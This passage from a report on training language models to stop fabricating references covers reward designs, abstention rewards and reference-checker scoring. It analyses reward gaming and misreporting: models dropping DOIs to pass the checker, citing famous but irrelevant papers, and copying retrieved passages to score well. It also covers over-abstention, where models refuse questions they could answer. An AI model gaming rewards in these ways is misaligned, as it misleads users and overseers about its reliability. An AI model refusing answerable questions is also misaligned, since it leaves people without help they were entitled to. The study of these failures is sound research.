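| 1,250, constant rate | −1.38 | 79.2% | 7.5 |
| 1,479, constant rate | −1.41 | 79.7% | 7.7 |

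By step 750, the number of verified references in the 160 answers had risen 71%, from 168 to 287. The number of fabricated ones had barely changed, falling from about 990 to about 945 (6.2 to 5.9 per answer), as inferred from the table. The share of answers in which every reference was fabricated fell from 39% to 28%.

The improvement is probably real. Scores rose on 30 of the 40 questions, and if training had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about once in 450 tries. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Goyal picked the best version of the model using the same 40 questions, which tends to inflate the result, and trained each model with only one random seed. However, every trained version in the table did better than the untrained model.

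The decline after step 750 may be chance, since none of the differences is statistically significant. The 3B model also peaked at step 750, and had fallen back towards its starting score by step 1,250. Goyal tested whether the model had become less cautious in its wording and whether the scores within groups had become too similar to learn from, and found no sign of either. Goyal prefers a third explanation, that the updates gradually moved the model so far from its original state that they damaged its memory of real papers.

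Training took little compute, partly because Goyal updated a small set of added weights instead of the full model. It ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and each step took about a minute, so 750 steps took roughly 12.5 hours. Look-ups were a bottleneck. Goyal dropped a third index, Semantic Scholar, because its request limits slowed training and it had not changed any verdicts in a trial on 47 references.

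The evidence for the checker's accuracy comes from the same 47 references. It accepted no fabricated references and wrongly rejected about 7.7% of the genuine ones. But it accepted 35 of the 47, so at most 12 can have been fabricated, which is too few to rule out that it would accept 20% of fabricated references. Goyal calls the checker "unspoofable", which is a strong claim to base on such a small trial.

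The untrained 70B model fabricated 68.5% of its references on the same questions, so switching to a larger model reduced fabrication more than training the small one. Goyal did not have the computing power to train the 70B model, and the effect of the reward on a model that has already memorized more papers is unknown.

Goyal also did not make the comparison of rewards that Naboulsi called for. There was no second run with a random reward, or with one that counted references without checking them, so some of the gain could come from further training on medical questions instead of from the reward itself. The project has not been peer reviewed.

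### Checks for gaming

A model can sometimes raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Goyal looked for this in six ways. The first four were simple counts:

- The five most reused references made up 1.6% of citations both before training and at step 750, so the model had not learned a few real papers to paste into every answer.
- About 10% of references were duplicates within an answer, as before.
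- The citation markers in the text always matched the reference list.
- No sentence had four or more citations.

The fifth check looked at the answers that scored above zero. Before training, these averaged only 2.5 references, compared with 7.2 for all answers, which suggests that they scored well by citing little. At step 750 they averaged 7.5, close to the overall average of 7.7. Goyal treats this as strong evidence that the model earned its scores honestly, but the averages for these answers come from at most three answers before training (1.9% of the total) and four afterwards (2.5%).

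The sixth check, on the spread of scores, is more convincing. Most of the improvement came from having fewer answers with only fabricated references, while the share of answers with positive scores hardly changed. A model that had learned to exploit the scoring would be more likely to produce a cluster of very high scores.

The share of references with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, fell from 54% to 14%. This may be the biggest weakness in the result, and none of the six checks covers it. Goyal sees the drop as more careful citing, because the untrained model often invented DOIs. But the checker rejects any reference whose DOI leads to a different paper, so a real paper cited with a wrong DOI counts as fabricated, while the same reference without a DOI can pass on its title and authors.

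Some of the fall in fabrication could therefore come from the model leaving out DOIs rather than from any improvement in which papers it names. In the untrained model's answer about irritable bowel syndrome, the checker rejected six of eight references, four of them because of the DOI. Removing the DOIs from the untrained model's references and checking them again would show how much of the gain remains. If 119 of the roughly 625 references with DOIs then passed, the rise in verified references would disappear.

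The same pair of answers shows another limit of the checker. One of the four references it rejected in the trained model's answer was a Gastrointestinal Society web page. Crossref and OpenAlex mainly index scholarly works, so the reward discourages the model from citing web pages, even genuine ones.

### Real papers on the wrong subject

The reward also ignores whether a paper is relevant to the question. One test question asked how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. Before training, the model cited a study of this effect in healthy volunteers. After training, it switched to better-known papers about cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The model's score fell more on this question than on any other, so citing better-known papers did not increase its reward here either.

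Rewarding existence alone could plausibly cause this drift, since Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled highly cited papers best. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of the most prominent medical journals, rose from 68 to 89 across the 160 answers. Citing famous papers can improve the answer to a broad question. For example, the trained model's answer about irritable bowel syndrome began with a real review from that journal. But famous papers often don't address narrower questions.

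This training can therefore replace fabricated references with real ones that do not support the claim, which are harder for a reader to detect. Goyal did not measure how many of the trained model's 287 verified references were relevant, so the number of useful ones may be lower.

### Rewards for citing retrieved documents

Most other training on citations gives the model a search tool and rewards it for citing what the search returned. This makes it much easier to check whether a source exists, because a program can compare the citation with a list of documents from the same session instead of searching the world's literature.

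Of these experiments, the one most similar to Goyal's is also much larger. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write peer reviews, using 72,000 examples and a search tool that covered about 593,000 computer-science papers. A review lost a point unless the title and identifier of every reference matched a paper in the search log. On 1,000 test samples, the score for this part of the reward rose from −0.82 to 0.86. If a review scored 1 when every reference matched and −1 otherwise, which fits the range but is not stated explicitly, the share of reviews in which every reference matched rose from about 9% to 93%.

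These figures reflect whether the model used the search tool as well as whether it fabricated references, because the test counts as a failure any genuine paper that the model remembered but did not retrieve. Su and colleagues report negative scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which had not been trained on this rule. Still, the change is far larger than Goyal's, and copying a reference from a search result is much easier than recalling one.

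The all-or-nothing penalty would not have worked for Goyal. Almost every answer from the untrained Llama model contained at least one invented reference, so nearly all would have received the same penalty, leaving almost no differences in score for GRPO to use. A score based on the share of real references lets training reward an answer with two real papers more than an answer with one.

Other designs check a citation against its source as well as confirming that the source exists. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports. Each passage that a search returns has an identifier, and the model attaches identifiers to the claims in its report. The citation reward is:

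reward = 0.6 × average support for claims + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved passage

A second language model judges whether the cited passage supports each claim and is relevant to it. A factual claim with no citation or an invented identifier scores zero for support. If a report cites ten identifiers, nine of them genuine, and its claims average 0.7 for support, its citation reward is 0.42 for support plus 0.36 for genuine identifiers, or 0.78. A report that cites nothing scores close to zero, so training doesn't reward the model for avoiding citations, and an invented identifier can never raise the score.

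It is unclear how much this reward contributed. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had stopped helping and calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it on again at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. This suggests that citation quality can decline when training relies on other rewards. But when they continued one run both with and without the citation reward, performance was comparable. The full training run, which also taught the model to search and write, took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours.

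They also describe a form of gaming that Goyal's model had no opportunity to learn, in which a model scores well for support by copying retrieved passages word for word. To counter this, a language model compares answers during training and writes new scoring criteria that penalise such behaviour.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted the citation reward for another 8-billion-parameter research model. They multiplied the share of valid identifiers by the share of cited passages long enough to be real claims, so the model gained little by attaching citations to fragments. They also gave smaller rewards for spreading citations through the report and for citing up to six different sources.

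In this version, whether sources exist has very little direct effect on the reward. The citation reward is 20% of the total, and the part that depends on valid identifiers is 40% of that, or 8% overall. If one identifier in ten is invented, the direct loss is at most 0.008 points, plus whatever the report loses because a claim has no support. Under Goyal's formula, changing one reference in ten from real to invented lowers the reward by 0.3. The scales are not strictly comparable, because GRPO adjusts for the spread of scores in each group, but in DeepRubric the other goals clearly count for much more. Its reinforcement learning took about 750 GPU-hours, with searches of local document collections instead of the live web.

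### When the model can choose only real papers

A developer can also prevent a model from inventing papers by having it select a retrieved record instead of writing a reference. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching Semantic Scholar or inspecting a result, and had to finish by selecting one of the papers it had retrieved.

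Goyal's reward did not account for relevance. Choi and colleagues gave the model 1 point if it selected the paper that the original author had cited and 0 for any other paper, even a real one. After training on 350 passages, its accuracy on 299 new ones rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. They used a separate set of 60 passages to choose which version to test, so their result avoids the selection problem in Goyal's.

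About 40% of the time, the model still failed to give the paper the author had cited. It might never have found that paper, or it might have found it and selected another. Some of the other papers it selected may have been good sources, because several papers can support the same statement and the test accepts only one. But the test was easier than ordinary research in one respect, because Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose missing paper appeared near the top of the results for at least one search based on the passage.

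A reward like this needs a known right answer for every passage, which published papers supply, but a developer can use Goyal's reward on any question because it only requires a way to look up references. As in Goyal's experiment, a larger model without the extra training did better. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, chose the author's paper 72.0% of the time with the same search tools.

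## Teaching a model to leave out a reference it does not know

Goyal's reward gave every answer without references the same fixed score, so it was poorly suited to teaching the model which references to drop. Other researchers give the model the highest score for a correct answer, a lower score for "I don't know" and the lowest for a wrong answer. Their experiments, described below, measured answers to factual questions and claims in longer texts. None measured how many references a model invents, so they are indirect evidence about references.

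### When a guess pays

Suppose that training gives 1 point for a correct reference and r points for leaving it out, and deducts c points for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average:

p − c(1 − p)

Leaving the reference out earns r. The guess is better if p − c(1 − p) > r, which rearranges to:

p > (r + c) ÷ (1 + c)

Suppose the model is 40% sure of a reference. If r is 0 and c is 1, the threshold is 50%. Giving the reference scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average and leaving it out scores 0, so the model should leave it out. If r is −0.5 and c is still 1, the threshold falls to 25%. Giving the reference still scores −0.2 on average, but leaving it out now scores −0.5, so the model should give it.

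Ordinary scoring sets r and c to 0, which puts the threshold at zero and favours guessing. Goyal's reward corresponds to r = −1 and c = 2, which gives a threshold of one third.

The rule describes what a model should do to maximise its score. Training produces that behaviour only if the model can tell a reference it is 40% sure of from one it is 60% sure of, and the updates push it towards the best policy. Several of the experiments failed to meet one or the other of these conditions.

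### Three-way rewards on short questions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the simplest version of the reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Like Goyal, they trained with GRPO. If one answer in a group is wrong and another is "I don't know", a two-way reward scores both −1, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher, so training makes it more likely. When a group also contained a correct answer, that answer scored highest, and abstention in those groups became rarer as training went on.

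They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The tests without retrieval are the closest to citing from memory. In those tests, averaged over the four sets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, and its correct answers only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's wrong answers fell further, from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. With the two-way reward, Llama gave more correct answers (36.7%) but never abstained and got the other 63.3% wrong.

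Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward. These are Llama's results on CRAG, with retrieval:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the largest gap between correct and wrong answers. But that measure counts an abstention as 0, so it favours a reward of 0. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer to the user, a reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 points to 49.2. Someone filing a court brief would probably want an even higher threshold, because a false citation there is much worse than a missing one.

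Llama was no worse at arithmetic after the training, solving 84.6% of a set of school maths problems compared with 83.0% before. An older method, R-Tuning, tunes a model on sample answers, with "I don't know" as the answer to every question that the model never got right. After R-Tuning, Llama abstained on 91.3% of the same maths problems and solved only 2.4%.

### Models that abstain too much

The right reward for abstaining differs between models, and a small change in it can have a drastic effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of abstentions.

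| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0 | 60.6 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 41.0 |

With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large for that. Granite's confidence probably differs little between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. It got 46.8% right before training, so if its confidence is about 47% on every answer, moving the threshold from 37.5% to 50% makes abstaining the better choice on nearly every question. Qwen3 4B got 67.5% right, which is above every threshold in the table.

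On open-ended maths, by contrast, Granite almost never abstained before training (0.03% of answers), so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the model never abstained afterwards. To change this, Jha and colleagues first tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of problems and got 26% wrong instead of 54%, but its correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

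Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced over-abstention to the early steps of training, when groups that mix wrong answers with abstentions greatly outnumber groups that mix correct answers with abstentions. The three-way reward favours abstaining in every group that mixes wrong answers with abstentions, so the model may learn to abstain before it learns to answer better. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% abstention. All its responses then scored the same, and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

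They also retrained both of Wei and colleagues' models with the same three-way reward, using Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83.0% of the test questions, and its correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same model abstained on about half of the Natural Questions set when it answered without retrieval. The teams trained on different questions, which probably explains some of the gap and suggests that the effect of this reward depends heavily on how hard the training questions are.

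KARL, their alternative, changes the reward according to what the model seems to know:

- If at least one answer in the group is correct, a correct answer scores 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions score −1.
- If no answer is correct, an abstention scores 1 and a wrong answer −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the KARL reward and the other half use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which keeps the model from learning to decline questions too early in training. In the second, all questions use the KARL reward. On Natural Questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7% and its correct answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 24.2%, and its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 26.3%.

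Most of the benefit carried over to biomedical questions outside the training set, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and its correct answers did not decrease. On a broad set of reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy dropped from 64.3% to 62.5%, compared with a drop to 53.4% under the three-way reward.

KARL has a drawback for anyone who wants a strict threshold. Suppose a model gets a certain reference right one time in ten. If it gives the reference in all eight answers of a group, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. In such a group, leaving the reference out would score as badly as inventing it. The mix of plain and KARL rewards also matters. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain reward in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again.

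### Training that collapses

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model stop answering questions whose answers it knows. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain this mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A model's readiness to answer is partly shared between questions, so penalties on hard questions also make it less ready to answer easy ones. Developers usually add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should counteract this. But if the model answers with probability a, the effects of the reward and the KL penalty are both multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once the model has almost stopped answering, little in training can make it start again.

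The collapse can happen only if answering everything would lose points on average, which means the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold. It is easy to miss because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points, which looks like progress on the training curve.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B by training it on a mix of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions held out from training, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, although it still got 94–97% right when forced to answer. This happened in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more, and then partly recovered.

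GRPO divides scores by the group's spread, so the size of the penalty stops mattering once answers become rare. A developer who sets c at 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% would then effectively be training with a threshold of 50%.

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, q, with each answer. In their experiments the score was:

score = 2Y + 1 − (Y − q)²

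In training, a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and the model reports how confident it is. A model that is 40% sure does best by reporting 0.4, and it always gains by being right more often. Only after training is a program used to withhold answers below a chosen confidence cut-off. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the easy questions and got 94% right. The same design would let a law firm and a student use one model with different cut-offs for references.

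The experiments cover a narrow case. Che and colleagues chose training questions that met the condition for collapse, and the model had to decide with its first word whether to answer or refuse. They used a small classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal state instead of having the model write it out. They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse because retrieval or carefully chosen questions raised the model's average chance of being right.

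### Scoring a long answer as a whole

An answer that cites sources usually contains many claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) designed a reward called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward) for such answers. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a program picked the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a second language model compared the whole answer with them. The answer scored 1 if nothing in it contradicted the passages and 0 otherwise.

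Training Qwen3 8B with Binary RAR cut the share of wrong claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over biographies and a second set of topics. On short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Rewarding the percentage of supported claims instead, with a scoring method called VeriScore, cut wrong claims in long answers to 40.6% but made the answers much less useful. The model's score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of answers to ordinary requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under Binary RAR. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore wrote vaguer statements that were easy to support.

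Under Binary RAR, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer. In the threshold formula, r = 1 and c = 0, so guessing lowers the expected reward unless the model is certain. Only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model wrote very short answers with little information.

The evidence is fairly good that Binary RAR, at the right setting, preserves general skills. Across ten tests of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 61.6 to 62.2 after training, while the smaller Qwen3 4B's fell from 58.7 to 58.2. When the larger model had to guess, it answered as many questions correctly as before training, so it had been withholding doubtful answers rather than forgetting facts.

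But Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of these skills fell by more than 10%, so the final model could not show a large loss. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, which suggests they did not apply the rule to it in the same way. If so, the comparison makes Binary RAR look better than it should.

Even a model that abstains often can be unreliable when it does answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, Qwen3 8B learned to abstain 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so about three in five answers were still wrong.

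### Answers that avoid error by saying less

After Binary RAR, Qwen3 8B's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong. This is the best evidence against the worry that cautious models are simply less informative. However, most of the claims in the model's biographies were already wrong before Binary RAR.

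*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which most claims were right. Long answers again earned a reward only if every claim had support, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B in two ways, one scoring only the final answer and the other also scoring a summary of the model's reasoning. The number of correct claims in this table is the total number of claims multiplied by the share that were right.

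| Test | Version | Claims per answer | Share right | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore (biographies) | Before training | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| | Answer only | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| | Answer and summary | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LongFact (broader topics) | Before training | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| | Answer only | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| | Answer and summary | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

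On LongFact, the better of the two versions lost about six correct claims per answer to remove about two wrong ones. A model that already cites accurately could lose good references in the same way. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by rewarding the number of claims, but accuracy fell. The effect on maths was mixed. Qwen3 4B's score on a 2025 competition fell from 50.0% to 43.3% or 47.5%, depending on the version, while MiMo 7B improved.

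Wang and colleagues also found that whether a model abstains can depend on the prompt. They trained a model on a mix in which half of the prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model no longer recognised any such questions. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's question.

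### Using the model's internal activity as the reward

Checking every claim against the web during training is expensive. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of language models, replaced the web checks with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe the method, which they tested on Google's Gemma 3 12B:

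1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labels claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, and the probes learn to predict the labels.
2. One probe finds the claims in a new answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
3. When a claim looks false, Gemma chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and this score is the main part of the reward.

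Goodfire claims that, by its own figures, it reduced hallucinations by 58% at about one ninetieth of the cost per intervention (each retraction or correction the system scores). Prasad and colleagues estimate that running the probes for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, and that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

The 58% reduction comes from the whole system, not just the trained model. The probes must run while the model writes, and the model must draft 32 versions of each correction so that the probes can choose one. The trained model alone hallucinated only 10% less. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it added another 35 points, because later text then contained fewer errors, and the corrections themselves added 13. An untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections hallucinated roughly 31% less.

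The side effects were small. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, down from 63.6, and its scores on most standard tests stayed within a point, though one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. Gemini also graded the final results with much the same procedure that produced the training labels, so the evaluation could contain the same mistakes as the labels.

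The experiment described in Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* is the only one of these known to have included questions about citations. This announcement, which accompanies the paper, lists citations among the eight subjects of the prompts but gives no separate result for them.

### Whether the results would carry over to references

These methods can work on references only if the model contains some signal of which references are doubtful. Naboulsi found such a signal in Tülu 3 8B, but a classifier trained on general statements did not detect it. A developer using Goodfire's method would therefore probably need to train the probes on real and invented references.

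The reward must also check that each work exists. Binary RAR penalises contradiction, and web pages rarely contradict an invented paper because they don't mention it, so an answer full of fabricated references could score 1. Replacing the contradiction test with a reference checker would fix this, but if the whole answer still got a single score, one fabricated reference would fail it. If each of eight references independently has a 90% chance of being real, all eight are real only 43% of the time.

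The answer to a short question is either right or wrong, but a reference can have the right title and the wrong coauthors. The developer must decide whether that counts as correct, and the threshold applies to the definition the developer chooses. The model also has to leave out a reference it does not know and keep the others, even when the user has asked for a fixed number, and nobody tested that here.

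Over-abstention could be a greater danger with references than with factual questions. Only 14.5% of the references from Goyal's untrained Llama 3.1 8B were real. That is far below the 50% threshold for r = 0 and c = 1, so the model would lose points by answering everything, and the condition for collapse would hold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be well above the threshold, since it named a real paper about three times in four in the test by Topaz and colleagues.

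The models trained in these experiments have between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for 2026 flagship models. For a comparison, developers would need to report error and abstention rates before and after training, and state what the training rewarded. Claude Mythos Preview's score on factual questions and the high rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 declined Topaz and colleagues' prompts don't allow this comparison, because neither result shows what the training rewarded.

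## How a reference checker works

A reference checker extracts a reference from the text, looks for the closest real record, compares the two and gives a verdict. Each step can fail, and an early mistake such as a garbled title can make a genuine reference look invented.

The invented reference from EMNLP 2025, "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", is a good example to follow through the steps. Its authors and journal are real, but its link opens the Canine paper by Clark and colleagues.

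### Extracting the reference and its fields

If the reference is already in a structured format such as BibTeX, which labels each field, the checker can go straight to the search. But most references have to be extracted from a PDF. *HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a program that extracts them on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection. It uses rules of thumb to find the reference list, then rejoins entries split across lines or pages. If the rejoining fails, a genuine title can lose half its letters, leaving text that is at most 50% similar to the real title.

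The checker then splits the text into title, authors, year and venue. Simple patterns often fail because citation styles arrange these fields differently and writers leave some out. HalluCiteChecker uses a small neural network that tags each part of the reference with one of 18 labels. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called CiteCheck on physics references. It tries fixed rules first and calls a language model only if the rules miss the main fields. The reference checker on AtomGPT.org, a website for scientific AI, starts with a language model called gpt-oss-20b and uses fixed patterns only if the model fails (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Hallucination Detector*).

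A language model handles unusual formats better, but it may split the same reference differently on different runs, which can change the verdict. It also misses fields. In a test on 100 fabricated references, the AtomGPT tool extracted authors from 78 and a venue from 44. Whether a fabricated reference passes can depend on how the checker scores missing fields.

### Resolving the identifier

The quickest way to check a reference is to look up an identifier such as a DOI or an arXiv number. In *HALLMARK*, a test set for reference checkers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) describe a program that looks up DOIs on doi.org. It flags a reference only if doi.org itself returns a "not found" error. It gives no verdict after a time-out, a rate limit or a server error. A checker that treated every failed request as a missing DOI would flag genuine references whenever the network was slow.

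The same program flags future years, years before 1900 and placeholder authors such as John Doe. These checks don't require a search. It also flags authors with one-word names, so it would flag real people who have only one name.

Many references have no identifier to check. In HALLMARK, only 46% of the genuine references had a DOI. A working identifier shows only that some work has that identifier, not that it is the work cited. The link in the EMNLP reference works, so a checker that tested only the link would pass it. The checker also has to fetch the record and compare its title and authors with those in the reference.

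Even then, a language model can give the identifier too much weight. Khajavi and colleagues found that the model comparing references with records sometimes accepted a reference whose link matched but whose title was completely different. CiteCheck therefore sends such cases for a second review, with instructions that a matching link does not make a reference correct. The EMNLP reference would get this review if CiteCheck found the Canine paper through the link.

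A checker can also be too strict about identifiers, as Goyal's was with real papers cited with a wrong DOI. It would be safer to search by title when the DOI doesn't match the rest of the citation.

### Searching for the closest record

Goyal adapted that checker from the tool in *CheckIfExist*. The tool first requests three candidate records from Crossref, and tries Semantic Scholar if Crossref returns nothing. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100, or if any field does not match, it searches both Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists.

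CiteCheck can search arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and then the web. In a timing test on 982 references, it found a candidate through Crossref for 28%, a web search for 26%, arXiv for 19% and the other two indexes for 6%. It found none for the remaining 20%, or 195 references. Since 326 of the 982 were fabricated, it must have found candidates for at least 131 fabricated references. Finding a candidate is therefore weak evidence that a reference is genuine, and the comparison has to be good enough to reject wrong candidates.

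Most of these tools search mainly by title. Sakai and colleagues argue that titles usually appear in full, whereas references often shorten author lists to "et al." and abbreviate journal names. The title is therefore a good way to find a record, but it isn't enough to confirm that the record is the right one. HalluCiteChecker compares only the title, so it passes a reference that has a real title and invented authors.

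### Scoring the match

To compare titles, *CheckIfExist* counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, known as the Levenshtein distance:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer title)

Kim and colleagues give "Attention Is All You Want" as an example of a near-miss for "Attention Is All You Need". Four of the 25 characters differ, counting spaces, so the similarity is 84%. HalluCiteChecker requires 90% and would reject the match. But an 80-character title can differ in eight characters, enough to replace a word, and still reach 90%.

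For authors, *CheckIfExist* uses the share of the real authors' surnames that appear in the reference. When every field matches well, it averages the scores for title, authors, journal and year, each out of 100, and adds up to 10 points if several indexes agree on the authors. The four fields have equal weight in this average. The AtomGPT tool uses a weighted score:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

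The table shows the results of both formulas for two references, each compared with the record for the Canine paper. The genuine reference cites that paper correctly but shortens the journal's name to "Transactions of the ACL", which is about 38% similar to the full name. The fabricated one is the EMNLP reference, with an assumed title similarity of 25%.

| | Genuine | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 100 | 25 |
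| Authors | 100 | 0 |
| Journal | 38 | 100 |
| Year | 100 | 100 |
| Equal-weight average | 84.5 | 56.3 |
| AtomGPT score | 90.7 | 30.0 |

*CheckIfExist* reports that a work exists if its score is above 50. On the plain average, even the fabricated reference would pass with 56 points, 50 of them from the real journal and matching year. The tool prevents this by using the average only when all the fields match well, and by deducting 20 points for a wrong title, 20 for wrong authors and 10 to 20 for each author who appears to be invented. With three such authors, the EMNLP reference would score below zero. The genuine reference might lose 10 to 20 points for its abbreviated journal, but would stay above 60.

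A different formula applies when the title is more than 80% similar but the authors are less than 90% similar:

score = title − 0.5 × (100 − authors)

A real title with entirely wrong authors scores exactly 50, just too low to pass. If one of the four authors is right, the score is 62.5. A correct reference to "Clark et al." also scores 62.5, because it contains only one of the four surnames. Only the deduction for invented authors separates this ordinary abbreviation from a reference with the right first author and invented coauthors.

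The AtomGPT tool scores authors the other way round, by the share of cited authors who appear in the record. "Clark et al." therefore correctly scores 100 for authors. A reference to the Canine paper with Clark and three invented coauthors scores 25 for authors, and 81 overall if the title and journal are right. The tool labels any reference that scores 80 or more "verified", including this one. The paper does exist, but a user could easily take the label to mean that the details are right too.

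The tool labels scores from 60 to 79 "partial" and lower ones "likely hallucinated". An exact title match earns 60 points by itself, so a reference with a real title and the wrong authors is never labeled "likely hallucinated". If the tool extracts no authors or journal, it uses the title's score in their place, so a real title alone can score 100. Of six fabricated references that the tool wrongly verified, it had extracted no authors for two.

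Neralla and colleagues conclude that a checker should give more weight to authors, because nearly all the fabricated references in their test had authors who matched no real paper. The arithmetic supports this, but their test contained no genuine references, so it can't show how often such a checker would flag a correct reference with misspelled or abbreviated names.

### When a language model makes the comparison

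A formula that compares letters rates "Transactions of the ACL" as a poor match for the journal's full name, but a language model can recognise the abbreviation. In CiteCheck, the model receives the reference and the closest record found by the search, then gives a score from 0 to 10 with reasons. It is instructed to ignore differences in punctuation and to accept "et al.". Because it has the record to compare against, it does not have to rely on memory to judge whether the paper exists.

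CiteCheck then uses fixed cut-offs to label each reference by its score. A score of at least 7.25 means an exact match, a score from 1.25 up to 7.25 means a real work with wrong details, and a lower score means a fabricated reference. Khajavi and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on 190 physics references. The lower cut-off fits poorly with their instructions to the model, which reserve scores of 2 and 3 for references that are heavily corrupted or describe a different paper. CiteCheck would normally label such references as real works with errors. Anyone using CiteCheck in another field should test the cut-offs again.

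*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It labels a reference "fake" unless the title, authors, identifier, venue and year are all consistent with the evidence. The label therefore includes real works cited with a wrong detail, which CiteCheck separates from fabrications.

### Papers with more than one version

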